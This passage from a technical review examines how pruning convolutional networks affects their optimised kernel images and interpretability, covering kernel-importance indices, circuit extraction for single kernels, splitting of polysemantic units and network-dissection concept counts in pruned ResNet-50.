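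When Abbasi-Asl and Yu used the index to remove half the kernels of a single AlexNet layer without retraining, accuracy was 16% to 25% higher than with the best alternative rule, which ranks kernels by their outgoing weights. With retraining, the pruned networks reached 50–52% accuracy, compared with 57% for the unpruned network.

### Colour kernels and groups of similar kernels

Of the first 20 kernels that the algorithm removed from AlexNet's first layer, 15 were selective for colour, as were 14 of the first 20 removed from the second layer. The first-layer kernels with the highest index were edges and stripes at different orientations and scales. Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape often matters more than colour for recognising objects.

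They do not report how many colour kernels each layer contains, so it is hard to judge whether 15 among the 20 removed is a lot. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who split AlexNet between two graphics processors, found that the 48 first-layer kernels on one processor were mostly colour-specific and the 48 on the other mostly ignored colour. If the same holds here, about half the kernels are colour kernels, and 20 drawn at random would include about 10. A random draw would include 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the preference for removing colour kernels is probably real but weaker than "15 of 20" suggests.

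The first-layer labels come from printed weights. For the second layer, Abbasi-Asl and Yu ran a million patches of natural images through the network and looked at the nine that excited each kernel most. They made no optimised images. Colour and texture often occur together in natural patches, so "colour kernel" is a less certain label in the second layer. If all nine patches show grass, the kernel may be responding to green, to fine vertical lines or to both.

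Abbasi-Asl and Yu then sorted the 256 second-layer kernels by hand into 20 groups with similar patches, and ran the pruning algorithm until accuracy fell to 54%, by which point it had removed 103 kernels. The algorithm tended to leave at least one kernel in each group, which they take as a sign that it identifies redundant kernels.

Random pruning would also have left at least one kernel in nearly every group. If 40% of the kernels are removed at random, a group of eight has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of disappearing completely. The study compares the accuracy of its method with that of random pruning, but not their effects on the groups. The published figure also covers only 11 of the 20 groups and 21 of the 103 removed kernels.

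The groups that lost almost nothing are more informative:

| Layer and pattern | Kernels in the group | Removed | Expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, diagonal | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Layer 2, opposite diagonal | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Layer 2, curves | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Layer 3, diagonal | 7 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Layer 3, dog heads | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Layer 3, blobs | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |

The second-layer results for diagonals and curves are unlikely to be chance, even allowing for some selection in which groups appear. They are evidence against the idea that pruning discards whatever looks repetitive, since the algorithm kept all eight kernels that look alike. These kernels may differ in ways that nine patches don't show, such as the exact angle or spacing of the lines. In the third layer, Abbasi-Asl and Yu interpret the loss of half the dog-head and blob kernels as evidence of redundancy, but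 random removal would take a similar share.

Which kernels survive also depends on the pruning rule. In LeNet, the accuracy index and the rule based on outgoing weights gave similar accuracy but kept different kernels. When each rule kept 8 of the 20 first-layer kernels, they shared four, compared with about three expected by chance. When each kept 10 of the 50 second-layer kernels, they shared six, compared with two by chance. Several sets of kernels can therefore work about equally well, and a picture of the "important" kernels in LeNet's first layer would look quite different under the other rule.

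### Prunable units and redundant units

A kernel may have a low importance index because other kernels supply the same information, or because later layers don't use its output. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases. It calls units *prunable* if removing them hardly changes the network's outputs, and *redundant* if their responses are a weighted sum of the responses of other units in the same layer.

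They prove that the two properties are independent by building wide networks that compute exactly the same function as a narrow one. Take a unit with response $u$ in the narrow network's last hidden layer, and let $\theta$ be the weight that connects it to an output. The wide network has two copies of the unit, with the weights

$$\tfrac12(\theta+b)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(\theta-b),$$

where $b$ is a large number. Together the copies contribute $\tfrac12(\theta+b)u+\tfrac12(\theta-b)u=\theta u$, as before. With $\theta=2$, $b=100$ and $u=1$, the weights are 51 and −49 and the contribution is 2. Each copy is perfectly redundant, and their maximising images would be the same. But if someone removes the second copy, the contribution jumps from 2 to 51, so neither copy is prunable. Removal is safe only if the remaining copy's weight also changes to 2, which retraining could do.

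Conversely, a unit can be prunable without being redundant. If its response is unrelated to all the others but its outgoing weight is zero, removing it doesn't change the network's output, even though its maximising image could be the most distinctive in the layer. The images alone don't show that the unit has no effect. Similar images are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safe removal.

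Both kinds of surplus also occur in trained networks. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets of different widths on CIFAR-10. The wider networks mainly became more resistant to random deletions under one method of randomly initialising the weights, and mainly developed more strongly correlated units under another. Two networks with the same shape and similar accuracy could therefore lose quite different kernels to the same pruning method.

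### Optimised images from narrow and wide networks

If wide networks have more surplus units, the pictures of their units might be less clear on average. Casper and colleagues tested this with two versions of ResNet-18, one with a quarter of the standard number of kernels in each layer and one with four times the standard number. They also compared a quarter-width Inception-v3, a later relative of Inception V1, with the standard version. They picked eight random units at the end of each block of layers and made optimised images of them with the Lucid library, which searches in Fourier space and moves the picture randomly between steps. They ran each search for 256 steps.

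Each image's score was its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a lower score counted as more interpretable. A permutation test then compared the two network widths by reshuffling the scores many times and counting how often chance alone favoured the narrow network as much as the actual scores did.

In ResNet-18, the narrow network had clearly smoother images only in the last of the four blocks, where its average score was 12% lower. In Inception-v3, the narrow network had smoother images in 4 of 12 layers and rougher images in 2, with no clear difference in the other 6. Casper and colleagues conclude that width affects the images, but narrow networks do not consistently produce clearer ones.

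The result also depended on how the score was applied. Measuring the total variation of the images' Fourier transforms favoured the narrow network in only one Inception-v3 layer, which was not one of the previous four, and favoured the wide network in the same two layers as before.

Total variation is a doubtful measure of interpretability. A kernel that produced a blank grey image would get the best possible score, zero, while one that detects fine stripes or fur would score poorly even if every viewer recognised the pattern. Halving an image's contrast also halves its total variation without changing what it shows, and Lucid's settings affect smoothness too. Asking people to predict the units' responses, or using the Machine Interpretability Score, would be a more direct test.

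The researchers built these networks at different widths rather than pruning them. They trained each one from its own random weights, so a unit in the narrow network has no counterpart in the wide one. For pruning, the experiment offers only a hint that having fewer kernels doesn't by itself make the pictures clearer.

### Using the pictures to decide what to prune

Magnitude pruning cannot detect duplicate kernels. Two identical kernels have weights of the same total size, so they rank next to each other, and the method usually keeps both or removes both. Two research teams have tried to correct this by making a maximising image for every kernel in the dense network, grouping similar images and pruning within each group.

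In *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning*, Qin, Yu and Liu (2018) sorted the images with k-means, which forms a chosen number of groups around their averages. In VGG-16 this gave between 14 and 61 groups per layer and covered about 93% of the kernels. They kept the remaining kernels, assuming that these had unique functions. They removed roughly the same share of kernels from every group in a layer, so large groups lost more kernels than small ones. They started with the kernels whose responses had the least influence on the network's error, according to the gradient.

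They compared this with removing the kernels that have the smallest weights, and with Taylor pruning, which uses gradients, not the pictures, to estimate each kernel's effect on the error. The table gives accuracy after each method removed 40% of the kernels. ConvNet is a five-layer network related to AlexNet.

| Method | ConvNet on CIFAR-10, before retraining | After retraining | VGG-16 on ten ImageNet classes, before retraining | After retraining |
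|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 83.3% | 88.5% | 21.2% | 92.3% |
| Taylor pruning | 85.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 93.1% |
| Groups of similar pictures | 87.9% | 90.0% | 25.1% | 94.3% |
| No pruning | 90.1% | – | 93.8% | – |

Grouping by picture gave the best accuracy in both cases, which suggests that the pictures carry some information about what the kernels do. But if the method removed only true duplicates, accuracy should hardly fall even before retraining. This was roughly true for ConvNet, but on the ImageNet classes accuracy fell sharply to 25%, so many of the removed kernels did something that the remaining kernels couldn't do without further training.

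The similarity measure Qin and colleagues used may be partly responsible. It compares images pixel by pixel, using squared differences. A row of stripes with the values 1, −1, 1, −1 has a squared distance of 16 from the same stripes shifted by one pixel (−1, 1, −1, 1), but each row has a squared distance of only 4 from plain grey (0, 0, 0, 0). The measure therefore rates the two striped images as closer to a blank image than to each other. Activation maximisation often shifts a pattern when it starts from different noise, so two duplicates could easily end up in different groups.

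Hubens, Mancas and colleagues (2022), in *Improve Convolutional Neural Network Pruning by Maximizing Filter Variety*, reduced this problem by passing the images through the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and grouping the resulting features. They kept one kernel from each group, chosen by either magnitude pruning or movement pruning, which favours kernels whose weights have grown most during training.

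One of their figures shows the optimised images for AlexNet's first layer, with the half that each method removed greyed out. Without grouping, magnitude and movement pruning kept several similar kernels and removed some rare ones. With grouping, the remaining kernels were more varied, but this follows from keeping one kernel per group. The accuracy results are better evidence that variety is useful. At the highest sparsity tested, grouping raised the accuracy of magnitude pruning on CIFAR-100 from 35.7% to 39.3% for VGG-16 and from 59.1% to 60.3% for ResNet-18. On Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs of objects, it made almost no difference for VGG-16 (79.2% and 79.0%).

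Neither team tested a control that forms groups of the same sizes at random and prunes within them. Pruning within random groups would also depart from the strict ranking by magnitude, and this alone might help. Without the control, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the pictures.

### Local patterns in a fully connected network

The studies above concern whole kernels. *Sifting out the features by pruning* (Pellegrini and Biroli, 2021) examined which parts of a pattern survive when pruning removes single weights instead, using a network without convolution. Its input was ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and every unit in the first of its three hidden layers began with a separate weight for each of the 3,072 colour values. The network's design did not encode which pixels were neighbours.

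Each round of iterative magnitude pruning removed 30% of each hidden layer's remaining weights and rewound the rest to their values after 1,000 training steps. Accuracy rose from under 9% to over 12% by the time only 1% of the weights remained. Both figures are low for ImageNet but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

At that sparsity, a first-layer unit had about 31 inputs on average. A few units kept far more, and removing them reduced accuracy much faster than removing units with few inputs. The surviving inputs of a well-connected unit were mostly close together in the image. Many formed short vertical or horizontal lines or patches of colour, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, much like the edge detectors in a convolutional network's first layer. Similar patterns also appeared at different places in the image, although the network did not share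 weights between positions.

Pellegrini and Biroli printed the surviving connections and weights, along with the photographs that activated each unit most, but didn't optimise any images. This makes little difference for a first-layer unit, because a print of its weights is close to the result of activation maximisation under a norm limit, apart from contrast. They chose the clearest examples by hand from the most connected 5% of units. A sample of units from the middle of the ranking, with about 20 inputs each, showed no such structure.

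Two further experiments suggest that the patterns come from what the network learned rather than from pruning itself. When the researchers trained on a small fraction of the images, pruning no longer improved accuracy, and the surviving connections looked randomly chosen. The same happened when they merged the 1,000 classes into ten arbitrary ones. With ten meaningful classes, such as dogs and devices, the local patterns returned. Magnitude pruning seems to reveal a pattern only when training has made the pattern's weights larger than the surrounding noise.

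The later conference version, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022), compares several pruning procedures and finds iterative magnitude pruning particularly effective at bringing out this structure. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) reports that Pellegrini and Biroli argued, from a comparison with single-step pruning, that the repeated rounds are essential.

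A convolutional kernel covers only a small patch of its input at a time, so pruning can't make it local in the same way. Pruning might still remove noise by deleting small, meaningless weights from a kernel, leaving a cleaner pattern, at least in the first layer. This is plausible when training data are plentiful, but these experiments don't test it.

### The same kernels before and after pruning

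Very few studies show optimised images for pruned and unpruned versions of the same classifier. The clearest example is *Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper on grouping kernels by their pictures. The researchers removed the kernels with the smallest weights from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They then picked four surviving kernels at random from a late layer and made a new maximising image for each after every 100 steps of retraining.

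When Qin and colleagues pruned by magnitude, most of the surviving kernels' images changed dramatically during retraining. One that looked like a cat before pruning gradually came to look like a deer. Pruning by groups of similar images left the survivors' images much the same, and one that had looked like a cat still did after 700 steps. Qin and colleagues conclude that magnitude pruning removes kernels the network needs, and that retraining then gives the survivors new functions to compensate. Their longer paper on the grouping method includes the same kind of test, with one kernel for each pruning method, and reports the same contrast.

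If this is right, a kernel that inherited its weights can still come to detect something else during retraining. A difference between its pictures before and after retraining would then show how the network adapted to losing other kernels.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a handful of kernels judged by eye, and the workshop paper's examples for the two pruning methods come from different layers. No dense network was retrained in the same way for comparison, so some of the change might have happened without pruning. There are also no repeated images of the same kernel from different starting noise, and a kernel that responds to both cats and deer could produce either picture depending on that noise. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because the pictures change gradually over successive images and random starts alone would tend to make them jump back and forth.

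The difference between the two methods may also have a simpler cause: grouping reduced accuracy less, so retraining had less accuracy to recover and probably changed the weights less. A fairer test would remove fewer kernels by magnitude, so that both methods caused the same loss of accuracy, and then compare the pictures. If the magnitude-pruned kernels still changed more, the likely reason would be the choice of which kernels to remove.

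Other papers on pruning show "visualised" kernels using methods other than activation maximisation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) built *CNNPruner*, an interactive tool that displays the kernels marked for removal next to those that will stay. It doesn't synthesise the pattern that activates a kernel most. It uses guided backpropagation to highlight the parts of an existing photograph that the kernel responds to, so the pictures depend on the photograph as well as the kernel.

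*Pruning Filter in Filter* (2020) shows in diagrams which parts of VGG-19's kernels survive pruning. It divides each 3 × 3 kernel into nine strips, each holding the weights for all input channels at one position. In every layer, most kernels lost all nine strips. Most surviving kernels in the middle layers kept only one strip, while those near the input kept several. A kernel with a single strip can't compare neighbouring positions, so any shape in its maximising image must come from the kernels in earlier layers. Optimised images of such kernels would test how much spatial pattern a layer adds, but the diagrams include none.

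Recent work on specialised classifiers doesn't fill the gap either. In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) examined MicrobiaNet, a network with four convolutional layers that estimates how many bacterial colonies a picture contains. They made eight images for each of the first six kernels in every layer, optimising each image for 512 steps. Using the first six kernels avoids the bias of picking the clearest ones.

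The early kernels seemed to respond to simple textures, and one in the last layer to red blobs that vaguely resembled colonies. Zheng and colleagues found that the optimised images gave little insight into how the network counts. They also trained versions on balanced data and with fewer classes, but made no optimised images for those, and none of the versions was pruned.

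## Pruning a network down to the part that drives one kernel

The pruning methods described so far aim to keep a classifier accurate with fewer weights. Hamblin and colleagues instead choose one kernel in a trained network and remove as much of the network as they can while preserving that kernel's responses. The remaining part is a circuit for the kernel, sometimes small enough to draw in a single diagram. The researchers don't retrain the pruned network, so any change in the image that maximises the kernel's activation comes from either the missing weights or the search that produces the image.

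### Choosing the slices to keep

Hamblin and colleagues remove whole kernel slices, because each slice links two kernels in neighbouring layers and so corresponds to one line in a diagram. Write $f(\theta;x)$ for the chosen kernel's response to photograph $x$ when the network has weights $\theta$, and $\bar\theta$ for the pruned weights. The problem is

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i}\big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\bar\theta\|_0\le\kappa,\quad \bar\theta_j\in\{\theta_j,0\}.$$

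Here $\theta_j$ is slice $j$, $\|\bar\theta\|_0$ is the number of slices left, and $\kappa$ is the maximum number allowed. The last condition rules out retraining, since each slice must either keep its trained values or become zero.

Nobody can try every combination. There are about $4\times10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 slices out of 12,864, the numbers in the example below. The method therefore gives each slice a score and keeps the $\kappa$ slices with the highest scores. Each slice produces its own map of numbers $a_{h,w}$, which the kernel adds to the maps from its other slices. The score estimates how much $f$ would change if that map became zero:

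$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|,$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. The scores for all the photographs are then added up. At a single position, a slice with an output of 3 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.3, while one with an output of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 scores 1. The second slice matters more to the chosen kernel although its output is smaller.

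The score treats each slice as if it were the only one removed, so it can be misleading when thousands are removed together. Suppose two slices of an earlier kernel contribute 2 and −3 for some photograph. Their sum is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero, and both slices have a gradient and a score of zero for that photograph. If other photographs give the first slice a high score and the second a low one, the circuit keeps only the first. The earlier kernel then outputs 2 for the first photograph instead of zero.

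*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) reports a similar effect. When pruning methods selected the most important 10% of units for a given input, some of those units had been inactive for that input and became active only after pruning. A circuit can therefore reproduce a response through a pathway that the full network didn't use.

### How well small circuits reproduce a kernel

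Hamblin and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, VGG-11, Inception V1, ResNet-18 and a second AlexNet. They had fine-tuned the second AlexNet with a penalty that pushes whole slices and kernels towards zero, which lowered its accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. In each network they picked 60 kernels at random from the third convolutional layer onwards. They scored the slices on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, and made circuits with between 99% and 0.1% of the slices that lead to each kernel. They correlated each circuit's responses to the photographs with those of the original kernel.

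The test also included two other gradient-based scores. One multiplies each weight by its gradient, and the other repeats this calculation over ten rounds of gradual pruning. All three gradient-based scores performed about equally well and beat weight magnitude, even in the AlexNet with the sparsity penalty. This makes sense because a large weight may be important to the classifier but irrelevant to the chosen kernel.

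Some kernels were much easier to reproduce than others. In the AlexNet with the penalty, all 896 kernels in the last three convolutional layers had a correlation above 0.99 when half the slices remained. The correlations varied more as pruning removed more slices, but a few kernels were still well preserved when only 0.1% of the slices remained.

Correlation is a more lenient measure than the sum of differences in the formula. It ignores scale, so a circuit that responds a tenth as strongly as the original can still score 1. The researchers also took its absolute value, so a circuit whose responses fell whenever the original's rose would score just as well. They argue that the original responses are easy to recover from the circuit's, which is reasonable for photographs. The correlations may be slightly too high, because the researchers measured them on the same photographs they used to choose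 which slices to keep.

A kernel can also have more than one good circuit. When Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores to the same range in every layer, the new circuits preserved some kernels better and others worse. With 10% of the slices left, the new circuits included only 35–60% of the first layer, while the original circuits included almost all of it.

### A kernel that seems to detect a magenta dot

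The clearest example is conv3:56, kernel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. The researchers counted 12,864 slices leading to it. A circuit with only 13 of them, or 0.1%, gave responses that correlated highly with the original ones across the 2,000 photographs.

The circuit diagram shows each kernel as a maximising image and each slice as a line between two images. Thicker lines mark slices with higher scores, and a line's colour shows the average sign of the slice's weights. The thickest lines suggest that conv3:56 mainly detects a magenta dot in the middle right of its receptive field. The kernel's maximising image from the full network looks far more complicated, and anyone who saw only that image would probably guess a more complex function.

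Hamblin and colleagues make every image in the diagram by running activation maximisation on the circuit, so that the images match the connections shown. A second-layer kernel may combine dozens of first-layer channels in the full network but only one or two in the circuit. An image made from the full network would include patterns from connections missing from the diagram, so a reader couldn't explain those patterns from the circuit.

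For the same reason, they delete the bias of any kernel that has lost all its slices. Otherwise a kernel missing from the diagram would still add a constant to later layers. Deleting these biases changed the responses only in circuits that kept less than 10% of the slices, and usually only slightly.

These choices make the diagram consistent, but its images show what activates the circuit. They apply to the original kernel only if it responds to optimised images as the circuit does, and a correlation over photographs doesn't establish that.

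### Why nearly equal responses can give different pictures

A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Let $p$ be the strength of a magenta dot in a picture and $q$ the strength of a fine texture. Suppose the full kernel's response is $f=p+2q$ and the circuit's is $\hat f=p$. In photographs, let $p$ and $q$ vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The correlation between the two responses is then

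$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4\times0.01}}\approx0.98.$$

We can now optimise one picture for the circuit and another for the full kernel, with the limit $p^2+q^2\le1$. The circuit's best picture has $p=1$ and $q=0$, so it shows only the dot. The full kernel's best picture has $p\approx0.45$ and $q\approx0.89$, so it shows mostly texture. The correlation is high because the texture hardly varies in photographs, but the search can add as much of it as the limit allows. The circuit and the full kernel each give only 45% of their maximum response to the other's best picture.

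In this example, the full kernel's picture better shows what excites the kernel most, but the circuit's picture is the better guide to how it responds to photographs, because the dot accounts for 96% of the variance in that response. The same may be true of conv3:56, if the complicated parts of its original picture come from slices that rarely matter in photographs. But the circuit may have lost something important, such as a condition on what surrounds the dot, that affects too few of the 2,000 photographs to lower the correlation much. Testing the full network on drawn dots with different surroundings would help show whether it has.

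Photographs and optimised images can also take different routes through an ordinary network, as Geirhos and colleagues found for class units. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a later paper with Hamblin as corresponding author, tries to close this gap by starting the search from a photograph $x_0$ and maximising

$$a(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\big\|h(\tau(x))-h(\tau(x_0))\big\|.$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, and $h$ is the list of activations in a fairly early layer. The penalty biases the search towards exaggerating what the photograph already contains. With a moderate $\lambda$, the network's activations for the resulting pictures were more similar to its activations for photographs of the same class than the activations for those photographs were to each other.

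The penalty causes some of this similarity by keeping the activations close to those of a real photograph. Even so, this kind of search seems well suited to comparing a kernel with its circuit, because the circuit was selected to match the kernel on photographs.

### The unit for terriers and metal cylinders

A circuit can also preserve a kernel's responses to only some photographs. Hamblin and colleagues used such circuits to study conv5:9, a unit in the AlexNet with the sparsity penalty. It appears to be polysemantic, since the patches that excite it most show either terriers' faces or metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

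To find such units automatically, they took the 300 patches with the highest responses for each kernel and recorded how every kernel in the layer responded to them. If the patches fell into separate clusters, the layer as a whole responded differently to groups of patches that all strongly activated the chosen kernel.

Kernel conv5:9 may respond to both terriers and metal cylinders because they share a feature that people overlook, perhaps a texture of parallel lines. If so, a circuit that preserves the kernel's responses to terriers should also preserve its responses to metal cylinders. Alternatively, the network may detect the two separately and combine the results in this kernel.

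To find out, the researchers made one series of circuits from the terrier patches and another from the metal patches, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the slices. They measured error as the average change in response, as a share of the original response. As the circuits shrank, they lost their responses to the other group well before those to their own. The researchers also compared the smallest circuit from each series that kept the error on its own group below 15%. The two used much the same slices in the first layer but different ones in later layers, and their maximising images were clearly different.

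As a control, they divided the same patches at random, so each half contained both terriers and metal. The two resulting circuits preserved the responses to both halves equally well and shared most of their slices. The separation therefore depends on what the patches show. Another unit, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also split into two circuits.

This is good evidence against a single shared feature, at least for these two units. The maximising images are weaker evidence, because each circuit lacks slices that only the other group needs, so we would expect their images to differ. The researchers judged the control by its responses and shared slices, so we don't know how much the images from two nearly identical circuits would differ. The sparsity penalty may also have made the two computations easier to separate than in an ordinary network.

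Separate circuits also do not prove that a unit detects unrelated things. The AlexNet kernel conv4:53, for example, seems to detect concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations, then pruned the network to preserve the kernel's response to one arc. The circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that rotation, but not to arcs at other rotations. A second circuit, for an arc at a different rotation, shared almost no slices with the first (a Jaccard index below 0.1), though most people would say the kernel detects one thing, a circle. Two circuits with different images can therefore respond to parts of one shape, and only the photographs or drawings used to extract them show whether they do.

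The same kernel responded negatively to right-angled corners, and different circuits handled corners at different angles. These circuits may help the kernel tell circles from squares. An image that maximises the kernel's response wouldn't reveal them.

### Splitting a unit without cutting the whole network

Later researchers have separated polysemantic units with smaller changes to the network. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) removed nothing. For the 100 photographs that activated a ResNet unit most strongly, they calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed, again by multiplying activation by gradient. They then split the photographs into two groups according to how similar these contributions were. For one unit, the first group showed lipstick and the second showed wild boar. Each group defines a "virtual" unit. Because virtual units are not part of the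 network, the paper illustrates them with patches of photographs instead of optimised images.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the split part of the network, so that they could optimise an image for each half. Their main example is a ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Write its incoming weights as $s+u+v$, where $u$ matters mainly for clocks, $v$ mainly for cauliflowers, and $s$ is the rest. They replaced the channel with one that has the weights $s+u$ and another that has $s+v$. Adding these would count $s$ twice, so they subtracted a third channel with the weights $s$:

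$$(s+u)+(s+v)-s=s+u+v.$$

The network's output therefore stays the same. They did this for every channel in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic. On average, the first new channel's response was 114% of the original for photographs of the first class and −9% for the second. The other new channel's response was −21% for the first class and 125% for the second.

The original channel's MACO image mixed clock parts with cauliflower patterns, while one new channel's image showed mostly clock parts and the other's mostly cauliflower. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image, possibly because both channels use the weights $s$. Comparing these channels is cleaner than comparing whole circuits, because the earlier layers stay intact and only the channel's incoming weights differ.

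### Removing the circuit instead of the rest

Hamblin and colleagues delete everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) instead block the circuit itself to test whether the network needs it. They fine-tuned an Inception V1 on pictures of two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, then blocked the circuit for one object and measured accuracy on the classes that contained it. Accuracy fell most when they blocked units chosen by activation and gradient, and hardly changed when they blocked those with the largest weights. This different test supports the earlier finding that weight magnitude is a poor guide to circuits.

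In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) traced many small circuits for each photograph, starting from the units that the photograph activated unusually strongly. Removing all of a photograph's circuits from ResNet-50 lowered the average output score from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of units from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12. Both papers illustrate their circuits with photographs, so they don't show whether optimised images would change similarly.

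The photographs used to find a circuit can also determine what it contains. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied this for circuits that preserve a whole class, which *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) also looks for in vision transformers. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues ran the search 1,000 times, giving each photograph a 60% chance of being left out each time, and kept only the units selected almost every time. With the default settings for image classifiers, this guarantees with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one photograph wouldn't change which units they keep.

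In ResNet-101, the best stable circuits kept about 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy. The ordinary method kept 70% and reached 83%, while the full network reached 78%. But each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so one that always output "crocodile" would get a perfect score for that class. The units that the stable circuits left out are more informative than these scores. For "digital watch", many of them responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches.

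A circuit for a single kernel could pick up incidental features in the same way, which might then appear in its maximising image. Comparing the maximising images from several circuits, each based on a different sample of photographs, would show which parts depend on the sample.

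## Whether pruned networks are easier to interpret

A circuit for one kernel can be small enough to read because researchers have removed everything that this kernel doesn't need. Ordinary pruning also removes most of a network's weights, but it keeps those that the whole classifier needs, so the result may be no easier to understand. Frankle and Bau set out three hypotheses:

- Pruning makes no difference to interpretability until it removes so many weights that accuracy falls.
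- Pruning makes a network easier to interpret, because the unnecessary weights only obscured a simpler function.
- Pruning makes a network harder to interpret, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its representations, and human concepts become harder to detect in them.

Some evidence supports each hypothesis, partly because researchers have measured interpretability in very different ways. Some label or score single units, others judge heat maps of the network's decisions, and a few count the parts of the network required for a decision.

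### How network dissection labels a unit

Frankle and Bau used network dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. It relies on a collection of pictures called Broden, with labels for over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The method treats each unit as if its job were to find those pixels:

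1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's channel.
2. Find the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each channel to the size of its picture, and mark the pixels above that value. Call the marked region $M(x)$.
4. Compare it with the region $L_c(x)$ that has the label $c$, using the ratio

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

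IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The unit gets the label with the highest ratio if that ratio is above a threshold. Bau and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04, and Frankle and Bau used 0.05.

These thresholds are low. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels across all the pictures, grass covers 30,000, and the two overlap in 2,000. The ratio is 2,000/38,000 ≈ 0.053, so the unit counts as a grass detector even though four fifths of the pixels it marks show something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that a label doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

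The 0.5% rule partly explains the low ratios. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels can't score above 0.05, even if every marked pixel is correct. A low ratio may therefore mean only that the concept covers a large area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks. For a comparison of dense and pruned networks, a stable ranking matters more than the exact number of labelled units.

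People agreed with the labels more often in late layers. Bau and colleagues showed raters the picture regions that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and asked whether a label described most of them. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. If a unit detects something that Broden has no label for, that detection does not count towards the unit's score.

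A network can classify accurately even if few of its units match a recognisable concept. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures from which the next layer could recover the originals exactly. The network could therefore classify pictures as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A pruned network could in principle keep its accuracy and lose its interpretable units in the same way.

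### Concepts in a pruned ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau tested whether this happens in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from three random starts. They used iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding. They describe removing the weights with the "highest magnitudes", but evidently meant the lowest, since the methods they cite remove the smallest weights. After each round, they counted the labelled units among the 2,048 in the last group of layers and the distinct concepts those units covered.

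Both counts stayed about level until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point, which supports the hypothesis that pruning doesn't affect interpretability until it harms accuracy. The paper's abstract puts the turning point at more than 90% of weights removed, but 16.8% remaining is 83.2% removed. In the one network whose concepts Frankle and Bau broke down by type, scenes and objects fluctuated most and were the most likely to disappear under heavy pruning.

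Some units lost their labels while the total number of labelled units was still level, so others must have gained labels. With 89% of the weights removed, only a little over half of the units kept their original label.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, describe a process that could produce this pattern. They trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, a task simple enough that each feature can be read directly from the weights. After pruning and rewinding, retraining often rebuilt the same feature on a different unit. In one example, a feature moved away from a unit that would otherwise have carried four features. If something similar happens in ResNet-50, the network can keep its concepts while a given kernel's maximising image changes completely. But Bebchuk and Shavit claim to explain only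 small networks that compute logical formulas, so this is only a plausible account of the ResNet-50 result.

Frankle and Bau removed single weights, which left every unit in place. They point out that removing whole kernels might have a different effect, because it leaves fewer units to represent the same concepts. An experiment by Bau and colleagues gives some reason to expect that fewer concepts would be represented. When they tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 units to 768, the number of distinct concepts rose, although accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Pruning kernels may therefore remove few concepts from a very wide layer but more from a narrow one.

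### Other scores for single units

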